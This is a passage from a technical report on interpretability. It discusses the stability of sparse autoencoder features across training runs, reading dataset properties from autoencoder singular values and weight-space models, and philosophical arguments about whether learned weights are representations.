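| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The most stable type of autoencoder reconstructed the activations worst. More training made TopK autoencoders more stable only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of their decoder columns were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Switching off unstable units damaged the reconstruction much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

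Lim and colleagues found that stability also depends heavily on k. In Pythia 70M, about 64 per cent of columns reappeared in both other runs at k = 64, and 56 per cent at k = 128, but only 3 per cent at k = 256. Most hidden units were hardly ever active at k = 256, but this explains only part of the drop, since only about 16 per cent of the remaining units were stable. The spark condition can barely hold at k = 256, because it requires any 512 columns to be linearly independent and the activations have only 512 dimensions.

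They could also predict from a single run which columns would reappear in other runs. The best single predictor was a column's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same decoder, which can be computed from the weights alone. Given one stable and one unstable column, it ranked the stable one higher 82 per cent of the time. Columns more similar to their neighbours were more stable, although they had expected the opposite.

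### What instability says about the data

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable columns are different ways of dividing up the same part of the activation space. They found that the unstable columns of one run spanned nearly the same space as those of other runs. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that two networks can represent the same curved feature, such as a circle, with columns at different points on it.

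Neither explanation is complete. The unstable columns had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so any subspace they share is large. Columns placed differently around a circle in a plane would often still pass the usual test, a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows angles up to 45.6 degrees. If each network has at least four evenly spaced columns in the plane, every column has a match however far one set is rotated.

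The same calculation complicates an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, who generated artificial data with 20 features in a single plane. The columns for these features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane cannot explain this if the columns were well spread out, so they were probably bunched together or pointed partly outside the plane.

Most matches in real networks don't seem to be accidental in this way. Lim and colleagues compared the hidden activations of matched units and found a median correlation of 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

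A column that appears in only one run is therefore weak evidence about the data, even if its label makes sense. One that recurs in nearly every run is better evidence, provided the runs had different starting weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one proposed type of autoencoder to shared starting weights. The studies by Paulo and Belrose, by Gerasimov, and by Lim and colleagues also kept the order of the training data fixed across runs, which Lim and colleagues think makes matches easier to find.

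However, decoder columns that recur across training runs need not be the true variables. PCA finds the same directions every time if the variances are distinct, whether or not each direction has a meaning of its own. Whether columns recur also depends on the language model, not just the text. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few columns were stable, although automatic labelling could still give them high scores.

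For a circular variable, comparing groups of columns makes more sense than comparing individual columns. An experimenter could repeat Engels and colleagues' grouping on networks with different starting weights, measure the angles between the planes, and check whether the days or months keep their order. If they do, the circle is reproducible, even if every column differs between networks.

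## Using an autoencoder's parameters to describe its dataset

Each weight plot so far shows a single network, with a point for every input channel or hidden unit. We can also compare whole networks. Suppose we train one autoencoder on each of a hundred datasets and plot each network as a single point, with all its weights as coordinates. Do networks trained on similar datasets end up close together, and can we work out how the datasets differ from the weights alone?

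Describing a dataset is a different problem from finding a latent variable. In Farrell's ring inputs, the angle varies from one input to the next, while the tuning width σ can differ only between datasets. Networks trained with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 can both have a ring in their decoder rows, so the ring doesn't distinguish the two datasets, but the variances differ because fast waves are relatively stronger when the tuning is narrower.

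### Singular values as a description

Raw weights are poor coordinates for describing a dataset. If two linear autoencoders with ten hidden units are trained on the same data with a weak L2 penalty but from unrelated starting weights, their decoder matrices differ by a random rotation or reflection. The squared distance between these matrices averages about 20, the same as for two unrelated matrices of the same size.

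Nikitina, Bishuk and Bakhteev (2026) instead describe a dataset by a vector built from the singular values of the autoencoder's weight matrices. Their theorem links these values to the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. They test the description on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, two collections of small images.

Singular values ignore rotations for a simple reason. Write the SVD of a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. If R is a rotation or reflection, then

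WR = UΣ(RᵀV)ᵀ.

The columns of RᵀV are still perpendicular and of length 1, so UΣ(RᵀV)ᵀ is an SVD of WR with the same Σ. Reordering the hidden units or flipping their signs also multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix. In a deep network, reordering one layer permutes the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next, and both keep their singular values. A stretch changes the singular values, so the analyst still has to account for any stretch in A or, in a ReLU network, the scaling of each unit.

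For a linear autoencoder, the link to the covariance follows from the formula for the penalised minimum. With an averaged loss, a direction of variance κ has the singular value s = √(1 − λ/κ) in W_out, so

κ = λ/(1 − s²).

In the eight-channel ring with λ = 0.5, the singular values are 0.935 and 0.707, twice each, and the formula returns the variances 4 and 1. An analyst who doesn't know λ can still find the ratio of two variances, since λ cancels:

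κ₁/κ₂ = (1 − s₂²)/(1 − s₁²).

On a ring with narrow Gaussian tuning, this ratio gives the tuning width σ through σ² = ⅔ ln(κ₁/κ₂), where κ₁ and κ₂ belong to the waves with one and two cycles.

All of this information comes from the penalty. Without a penalty, the singular values of W_out are the stretch factors of A, which come from the starting weights. A very weak penalty is little better in practice. With λ = 4 × 10⁻⁶ and κ = 4, s differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻⁷. An error of 10⁻⁷ in s, slightly larger than the rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, then changes the estimate of κ by about 20 per cent.

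In unpenalised training, the drift caused by SGD also makes the weights reflect the variances, but the size of this effect depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Researchers should therefore attribute a difference in networks' singular values to the data only if the networks were trained in the same way.

### Datasets that look alike

A linear autoencoder's singular values encode how much variance the data has in each principal direction, but not the directions. Two datasets with the same covariance eigenvalues but different eigenvectors therefore produce the same singular values.

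Scrambling the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix but leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. Turning every image on its side is one such scramble, so we cannot tell from the singular values which way up the images were.

This extends to nonlinear networks if they are fully connected. If a network's starting weights are scrambled in the same way as the pixels, it trains just as the original does, except that its input channels are renumbered. When the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the singular values have the same distribution for both datasets. A convolutional network could behave differently, because its filters depend on which pixels are neighbours.

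Singular values can also fail to show the shape of a latent variable. With suitable scaling, the random mixture of cos θ and sin θ has nearly the same two variances as a ring of channels whose tuning curves contain only the one-cycle wave. The singular values therefore don't show whether the decoder rows form a cloud, as they do for the mixture, or a circle, as they do for the ring.

If the datasets have the same input channels, an analyst can keep the missing information by comparing the full products W_out W_in, in which A cancels. Without a penalty, these products contain the directions but not their variances, so they complement the singular values. Singular values can be compared even when the datasets have different numbers of channels.

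High accuracy at telling image collections apart is hard to interpret without controls. Doubling the contrast of every image quadruples every κ, so a classifier might succeed by detecting contrast alone. Rescaling each dataset to the same total variance removes that cue. A second control is a classifier that receives the covariance eigenvalues computed directly from the images. If it does just as well, the only advantage of using the autoencoder is that the classifier can work without the images. Separating subsets of one collection is also a harder test than separating photographs from pictures of clothes.

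### Learning a code from many networks

A researcher can also train a second model on the weights of many networks, instead of choosing a summary in advance. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image classifiers with different datasets, architectures and optimisers, and saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights. They trained other networks to identify these choices from the weights. These networks could identify a great deal about a classifier's training from a small run of consecutive weights, taken from a random place in the classifier.

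*MLDS* (2021) describes a test closer to this report's question. Each network learned from data generated by one of several machines or automata, and a classifier was used to identify the source from the network's flattened weights. The results below are for 1,000 example networks per source.

| Classifier | 5 sources (two collections) | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 100% and 99% | 46% |
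| Naive Bayes | 99% and 97% | 23% |
| Random forest | 100% and 99% | 5% |
| Decision tree | 87% and 88% | 3% |

The scores are above the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 100 sources, so the weights clearly carry information about the training data. The classifiers were also untuned, and better ones would probably extract more. But naming a source the classifier has already seen is easier than describing a new dataset.

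Other researchers use autoencoders to analyze the weights of other networks. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) describes an autoencoder that compresses a network's flattened weights into a short code and then reconstructs them. An extra loss uses reordered and partly erased copies of each network to impose structure on the codes. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024) describes an autoencoder that processes the weights layer by layer. Its codes can be used to predict a network's properties and to generate new networks.

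Reordering leaves singular values exactly unchanged, whereas a learned code must be trained on examples to gain this invariance. However, a learned code can keep information about directions, which singular values discard. The information a code captures also depends on the collection of networks. All the networks in a *Hyper-Representations* collection learned the same task, such as classifying CIFAR-10, so their codes reflect differences between training runs, not between datasets. *WeightCLIP* (2026) builds on the layer-by-layer autoencoder and uses information about the datasets to shape the codes directly.

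### The effect of shared starting weights

A learned code works much better when all the networks start training from the same weights. Papa, Valperga and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Neural Field Representations*, measured the difference with neural fields, small networks that each store one image or shape. A neural field for an image takes a position as input and returns the colour there, so its training set is a single picture. They trained a classifier to identify the object from the network's weights alone, with ten classes in each collection.

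| Collection | Separate random starts | One shared start |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 37% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19% | 27% |
| A ten-class version of ImageNet | 14% | 20% |
| ShapeNet (3D shapes) | 32% | 71% |

These are averages over many network sizes and training lengths. The classifier already ignored the order of the hidden units, so the shared start must have helped in some other way. Papa and colleagues found that the shared start keeps the networks closer together, and that the networks move apart as training continues. They also found that more accurate reconstruction did not necessarily make the weights easier to classify.

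A shared initialization makes sense for an experimenter who plans to use the weights as data, but the 72 per cent obtained that way doesn't measure what trained weights reveal in general. An analyst who receives networks from different laboratories can expect, at best, results like those in the middle column.

A classifier can also identify a network's dataset from the network's starting weights. If all the networks for one dataset began with the same weights and all those for another began with a second set, the classifier could score 100 per cent by recognising the starting weights. A classifier may also recognise a network whose other snapshots were in its training data, so all the snapshots of a network belong on the same side of the split between training and test data.

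### Reading physical couplings from weights

Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Physics*, tried to recover known physical quantities from a collection of networks. They used φ⁴ theory, a simple model of a field on a square grid. The field has a value φ at each grid point, and a configuration with action S has probability proportional to exp(−S). The action contains a term that links neighbouring points, plus

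r Σφ² + q Σφ⁴.

The couplings are two numbers, here called r and q. When r is negative enough, the field values tend to share one sign, as the atoms in a magnet align. Otherwise they average to zero. A critical line in the plane of r and q separates these two phases.

The networks were normalising flows, which turn random noise into field configurations with the right probabilities. Training used only the formula for the action and the flow's own samples, so there was no dataset in the usual sense. The couplings serve as the dataset because they determine the distribution each flow has to learn. Göbel and colleagues trained flows for 361 pairs of couplings on a 19-by-19 grid and analysed 19,689 weights from each.

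The main method, JEPAWG, uses one network to encode the weights as a 16-number code and another to predict that code from the couplings. Training makes the code and the prediction agree. A linear readout of the code explained about 99 per cent of the variance in each coupling. The codes also lay close to a two-dimensional surface, with an estimated dimension of 2.01.

So the couplings were recoverable, but the method received them during training. The dimension is also weak evidence, because a code trained to match a smooth function of two numbers should lie near a two-dimensional surface. PCA, which did not use the couplings, gave an estimate of 2.34. An autoencoder gave 3.68, and a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its code during training, gave 4.88.

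Göbel and colleagues also trained encoders after shuffling which couplings belonged to which flow. When they shuffled the couplings completely, the readout explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in the true couplings. But these encoders fitted the false couplings as well as the original encoder fitted the true ones, at about 97 per cent during training. An encoder with that much capacity can apparently memorise any pairing of couplings with 361 flows, and the test for the true pairing used the same 361 flows. A test on flows that the encoder had never seen would be more convincing.

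The group also compared how well the methods generate the weights of a working flow for new couplings within the training range. The score is the effective sample size, the fraction of the flow's samples that count as independent draws from the correct distribution, so 1 is perfect. "Canonical" weights are those the group first converted to one standard version among all the equivalent ones.

| Method | Used couplings to learn the code? | Canonical weights | Raw weights |
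|---|---|---|---|
| JEPAWG | yes | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Autoencoder | no | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder | no | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| PCA | no | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The abstract reports that JEPAWG outperformed the other three methods, but this holds only for canonical weights. The plain autoencoder on raw weights has the highest score in the table. It also did slightly better when one coupling was outside the training range, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.56 for JEPAWG on canonical weights.

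Converting the weights to remove an ambiguity made three of the methods worse. Göbel and colleagues explain that the converted weights vary less smoothly with the couplings. For instance, one step sorts some of the network's components by frequency, so two components abruptly swap places when their frequencies cross. Conversion was also less necessary because the flows started from related weights and their components already matched.

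Göbel and colleagues first trained a conditional flow, a single network that takes the couplings as an extra input and computes most of its weights as a smooth function of them. For each grid point, they started a separate flow from the conditional flow's weights at that point and fine-tuned it for at most 1,000 steps. The starting weights therefore already depended on r and q. The group acknowledges that the smoothness comes from the conditional flow and that fine-tuning changed it only mildly. An encoder could probably recover the couplings from the weights before fine-tuning, and running it on those weights would show how much fine-tuning contributed.

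To guard against this, the experiments in the table used two conditional flows with different random starts, one for each half of the range of r. The weights now jump between the halves, but within each half they still vary smoothly by construction. The design also ties r to the starting model, which alone accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in r across the grid. The autoencoder's codes for canonical weights split into two clusters, one for each starting model, and showed no clear trend with either coupling.

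A test across grid sizes avoids some of these problems, because the encoder for a larger grid processed flows from a smaller one. Theory predicts that two grids behave alike when the distance from the critical line, multiplied by the grid's side length to the power 1/ν, is the same for both, with ν = 1 for this model. Göbel and colleagues looked for the ν that brought the codes of matching flows closest together. Over 15 pairs of grid sizes, the median estimate was 0.98, but individual estimates ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, and only five of the 15 confidence intervals included 1. The median was 1.21 when they used a second method to locate the critical line. They call this a qualitative test, which seems right.

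The better evidence comes from a small group of weights that the conditional flow did not adjust to the couplings. These weights rescale the field's average and its waves. They started from the same values at every grid point, so any variation between points arose during fine-tuning. Göbel and colleagues measured how quickly these weights changed as r and q changed. This rate's correlation with the susceptibility, which peaks at the critical line, was 0.67 for the weights acting on the average and 0.51 for those acting on the waves. No other group of weights showed a clear positive correlation.

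Here the weights do seem to reflect the physics, and no encoder was involved. However, fine-tuning stopped as soon as a flow was good enough. Flows near the critical line are harder to train, so their weights may have changed more only because they trained for longer. Giving every flow the same number of steps would test this.

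## When learned weights count as representations

People who work with neural networks use the word "representation" for both activations and weights. MIT's course notes generally treat activations as the representation of an input and weights as the mapping that produces it, but they call a network's weights and biases the "learned representation" when engineers reuse them for a new task.

This second usage is closer to connectionism, the research programme that explains thinking in terms of networks of simple units. *How do connectionist networks compute?* (O'Brien and Opie, 2005) dates connectionism's coming of age to two volumes that Rumelhart and McClelland published in 1986. Connectionists often say that a network's long-term knowledge lies in its connections, and that activations are brief events that draw on it. Philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge amounts to representation.

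### Explicit, potentially explicit and tacit

O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, adapt a classification by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The classification is easiest to see in a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. Information is explicit if the tape has a symbol for it. It is potentially explicit if the machine could write it out but has not. It is tacit if it exists only in the way the head works.

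O'Brien and Opie treat a stable pattern of activation in a network as explicit information. The weights hold potentially explicit information, namely every pattern the network would produce given the right input. This information always has an effect in a network because the weights that store it also do the processing, whereas a Turing machine must write it down before it has any effect. In a network, there is therefore no difference between potentially explicit and tacit information.

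An autoencoder trained on Farrell's ring fits this scheme only in part. While the network receives an input for 90 degrees, the code for that angle is explicit, and the weights hold the codes for all other angles in potentially explicit form. But no input makes the network produce a pattern that means "the channel at 90 degrees is next to the one at 93.6". The order of the channels is therefore only tacit, although it affects every output.

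### Can we say which weights store what?

Ramsey (1997), in *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?*, argued that connectionist explanations would lose nothing if we stopped calling weights and hidden units representations. His main argument about weights, quoted by O'Brien and Opie, is that all of a trained network's know-how is superimposed on all its weights, so no weight holds a particular command. In a conventional program, by contrast, we can often point to a stored rule that governs a particular step. Ramsey recommends describing trained networks as dynamical systems instead.

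Storage in a network's weights can be both distributed, with one item spread over many weights, and superposed, with the same weight used for many items. If it is only distributed, we can still identify the group of weights responsible for an item. Superposition makes it hard to attribute what the network does to any one item.

In an autoencoder with one hidden layer, Ramsey's objection is stronger for some items than for others. Almost every weight helps to reconstruct almost every angle, so whatever the network has learned about 90 degrees in particular is superposed. But with ten hidden units, a channel's place on the ring depends on the ten weights in that channel's decoder row. Changing those weights changes only that channel's output. The objection is therefore much weaker against the ring of channels than against the general claim that knowledge lies in the connections.

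### Weights that resemble spectra

O'Brien and Opie reply to Ramsey that weights represent things by resembling them in structure, as the distances on a map resemble the distances in a city. They tested this on a network that Laakso and Cottrell designed in 2000 to name colours. Its input is 61 numbers, which give the light a coloured card reflects at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. It has three hidden units and five outputs, one for each colour name.

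In the first comparison, 20 copies of the network were trained from different starting weights, and the correlations between their hidden-layer weights were scattered around zero across all 190 pairs. Reordering the hidden units can make two equivalent networks look unrelated, so these correlations don't show that the networks had nothing in common.

Next they trained networks on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. In a typical network, the 61 weights leading into each hidden unit, plotted by wavelength, had the same shape as the average spectrum of one colour. A hidden unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum is large when the input spectrum has a similar shape to the weights. The weights' resemblance to a colour's average spectrum therefore determines which spectra activate the unit. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the weights have content and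 that this content affects the processing.

The evidence for the resemblance is one typical network, judged by eye, and having three hidden units for three colours probably helped produce it. Rotating the code of a linear autoencoder can remove any such resemblance and preserves only the distances between channels. If resemblance gives these weights their content, those distances must resemble distances around the latent ring.

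Resemblance alone is also weak evidence. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how representational similarity analysis can produce contradictory findings when researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism from it. O'Brien and Opie's claim that the resemblance drives the processing is therefore the more important half of their argument.

### Clusters of activations instead

Other philosophers look for content in activations. When a network sorts inputs into categories, its activations for each category tend to form a cluster. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, treats these clusters as carrying content. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that philosophers should state which entities they take to carry content, and defends representation in connectionist systems on that basis. Shea's theory uses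 samples from outside the network to help identify the clusters, so an analyst with only the weights could not apply it.

O'Brien and Opie object that hidden activations are the products of processing, not its source. This is a fair description of an autoencoder's encoder, but the decoder computes its output from the hidden activations that make up the code, and they accept that activations affect later stages.

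Shea's proposal that clusters of activations carry content is harder to apply to a continuous latent variable, such as an angle. If the angle is equally likely to take any value, the activations form an even loop with no clusters, so something like a position on the loop would have to carry the content. The proposal fits the weekday circle in language models better, since Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters there.

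### Three tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding presents these as components that different theories can adapt, not as a definition. The criteria concern activations, so applying them to weights extends them.

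Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the first two criteria and drops the third. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory where it was printed. The map represents only the streets, because only the information about streets helps its owner get around. Someone who used the map just to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting any of its information.

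### What the information could be about

Yetman measures information by mutual information,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If X is the angle behind the current input and Y is the trained weights, the result is zero, because the weights are the same for every input.

The result can be positive only if we let the dataset vary. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to train on the ring or the segment. The toss creates one bit of uncertainty about the shape, and if we can always tell the shape from the trained weights, the weights carry one bit about it. If the choice is instead between the randomly mixed circle and the filled disc, which have the same optimal weights, the weights carry no information about the shape.

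The weights can also carry information about the order of the channels. Shuffling the eight channels of the small ring before training gives one of 2,520 possible orders, if rotations and reflections of the ring count as the same order. The octagon identifies the right one, so the weights carry 11.3 bits about it. The weights could therefore be about the general layout of the latent space: whether it closes on itself, which channels are neighbours and how far apart they are.

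A list of memorised examples would also carry information about the layout. Yetman discusses this possibility for language models and calls such a list a look-up table. It can return only what someone has put into it, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

The eight-channel autoencoder with four hidden units is not a table of this kind. The inputs for any five different angles determine the four-dimensional subspace that contains all the inputs, so a linear network that reconstructs those five perfectly will also reconstruct the inputs for every other angle perfectly.

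### The covariance objection

The strongest objection to calling these weights representations is that, in a linear autoencoder, they contain no information beyond the mean and covariance of the data. Anyone with the data can plot the ring from the covariance matrix without training a network.

The weights contain less information than the covariance matrix. For 100 channels, the matrix has 5,050 independent entries. A network with ten hidden units, trained without a penalty, keeps only the principal subspace, which takes 900 numbers to specify.

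This form of the objection applies only to linear networks. Conde Mendes and colleagues showed that a ReLU unit can learn a direction that the covariance does not reveal. But a broader version applies to every network. Training computes the weights from the data, some random numbers and the experimenter's choices, so it cannot add information about the world that isn't in the data and can, at best, make the existing information easier to find.

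One reply is that the weights can still be read when the data are gone. A company may delete its training data but keep the network, and a neuroscientist with a connectome has no record of everything the animal saw. The weights may then be the only remaining evidence about the inputs, which is a good practical reason to study them.

This reply shows that the weights are a record, but a record is not necessarily a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without involving any cognitive system. A printout of the covariance matrix would also outlast the data. According to the same paper, a representation has to play a role in the system's own operations, and that role has to depend on what the representation is about.

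An autoencoder uses the information in its weights, whereas a tree does not use the record of its age in its rings. If one input channel breaks after training and stays at its average value, the weights from the other channels still drive that channel's output. In an autoencoder with m channels and N hidden units that reconstructed its inputs perfectly before the break, they restore a fraction 1 − N/m of the missing signal. This is half the signal with eight channels and four hidden units, and about 90 per cent with 100 channels and ten hidden units.

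Yetman calls tolerance of small disturbances robust behaviour, and explaining it is one of the main reasons for talking about representations. However, networks trained on random mixtures also restore missing signals, although their decoder rows form no ring. Restoring missing signals shows that the network uses the covariance, but connecting this with the ring takes a further step.

### Does the network use the ring?

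Since a stretch can hide the ring without changing any output, the ring might seem to do no work. The answer changes if we remove the stretch first. Let P = W_out W_in, so that P_jk is the effect of input channel k on output channel j, and let d_jk be the repaired distance between the two channels. At the minimum without a penalty, P is symmetric and equal to its own square, which gives

d_jk² = P_jj + P_kk − 2P_jk.

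On an evenly spaced ring, if the hidden layer holds complete pairs of waves, every diagonal entry of P is N/m. Therefore

P_jk = N/m − d_jk²/2.

In the octagon with two hidden units, neighbouring channels are 0.38 apart and affect each other with strength 0.18, while opposite channels are 1.0 apart and do so with strength −0.25. So the distances on the repaired ring determine exactly what the network computes, and any change to them changes the outputs.

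This makes the ring causally relevant, but Yetman also requires that altering a representation change the behaviour in a way that fits what it supposedly represents. For the ring, moving a channel's decoder row to a new place should make the channel's output behave like that of a channel tuned to the new angle. The following test is a proposal with calculated results, not a published experiment.

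The eight-channel ring with four hidden units reconstructs perfectly. We can remove any stretch from its decoder rows and draw a smooth closed curve through them in the order recovered from the weights. We then move the row for 90 degrees along the curve to 157.5 degrees. If the network has a stretch A, we multiply the new row by A before putting it back. We use 157.5 degrees because no channel has its centre there. Moving the row onto an existing channel's point would copy that channel's output whether or not the points formed a ring.

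| Angle behind the input | Correct value for the moved channel | Predicted output after the move | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.71 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| 45° | 1.00 | −1.04 | −2.04 |
| 90° | 2.12 | 0.04 | −2.08 |
| 135° | 1.00 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| 180° | −0.71 | 1.81 | 2.51 |
| 225° | −1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 270° | −0.71 | −1.04 | −0.33 |
| 315° | −1.00 | −0.81 | 0.19 |

The reconstruction should fail badly at 45, 90 and 180 degrees and hardly at all at 0 and 315. The other seven outputs should not change. As a control, the experimenter can move the row equally far in random directions. This produces a mean squared error of about 2.9, compared with 2.1 for the move along the ring, so the evidence that the ring matters is the pattern of errors across angles, not their size. After a random move, that pattern will generally not match the tuning curve of a shifted channel.

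In a linear network on ideal data, algebra guarantees the predicted result, so running the test would only check the code. The test is more informative for networks with tanh units, like Farrell's. Even there, moving a row a short way between two of 100 closely spaced channels would almost automatically succeed, because their rows are nearly the same. A harder test would leave out a group of neighbouring channels before training, place a new row in the gap and compare its output with the tuning curve of a missing channel. If they matched, the curve between the trained rows would have a meaning that the training data had not directly supplied.

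### Could the weights be wrong?

The third test separates representation from mere information. *Is there a future for AI without representation? (2025)* explains that a representation can be false, whereas information, on one common usage, is always true. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age, and if someone miscounts them and gets the age wrong, the error is in the counting.

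If an analyst finds a ring in a network trained on readings from thermometers around a lake and concludes that an angle generated those readings, the analyst is wrong, but the network still reconstructs the temperatures correctly. The weights themselves can be wrong only if there is a standard they can fail to meet. Training provides one, because its purpose is to make the outputs match the inputs.

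If someone swaps the cables of the channels for 90 and 180 degrees after training, the weights applied to each cable still suit its old place on the ring. In the eight-channel network with four hidden units, the swap raises the mean squared error from zero to 1.5, or 15 per cent of the total variance. It seems natural to say that the weights now have the order of the channels wrong.

Harding points out that some theories do not count a failure as misrepresentation when a change in the environment caused it. On those theories, weights that fail for this reason are merely out of date.

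Yetman rejects the requirement altogether, because a representation can lead to success or failure depending on how a system uses it. Someone who follows a correct map with a reversed compass will reliably get lost. An autoencoder can fail in the same way. If we rotate the whole decoder ring by 45 degrees, every output becomes a perfect reconstruction of the wrong angle. Rotating the encoder to match makes every output correct again.

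Which direction counts as 90 degrees depends on the encoder, so the decoder alone cannot represent it correctly or incorrectly. The weights can more plausibly misrepresent the order of the channels, because after the cable swap no choice of A makes the reconstructions correct again.
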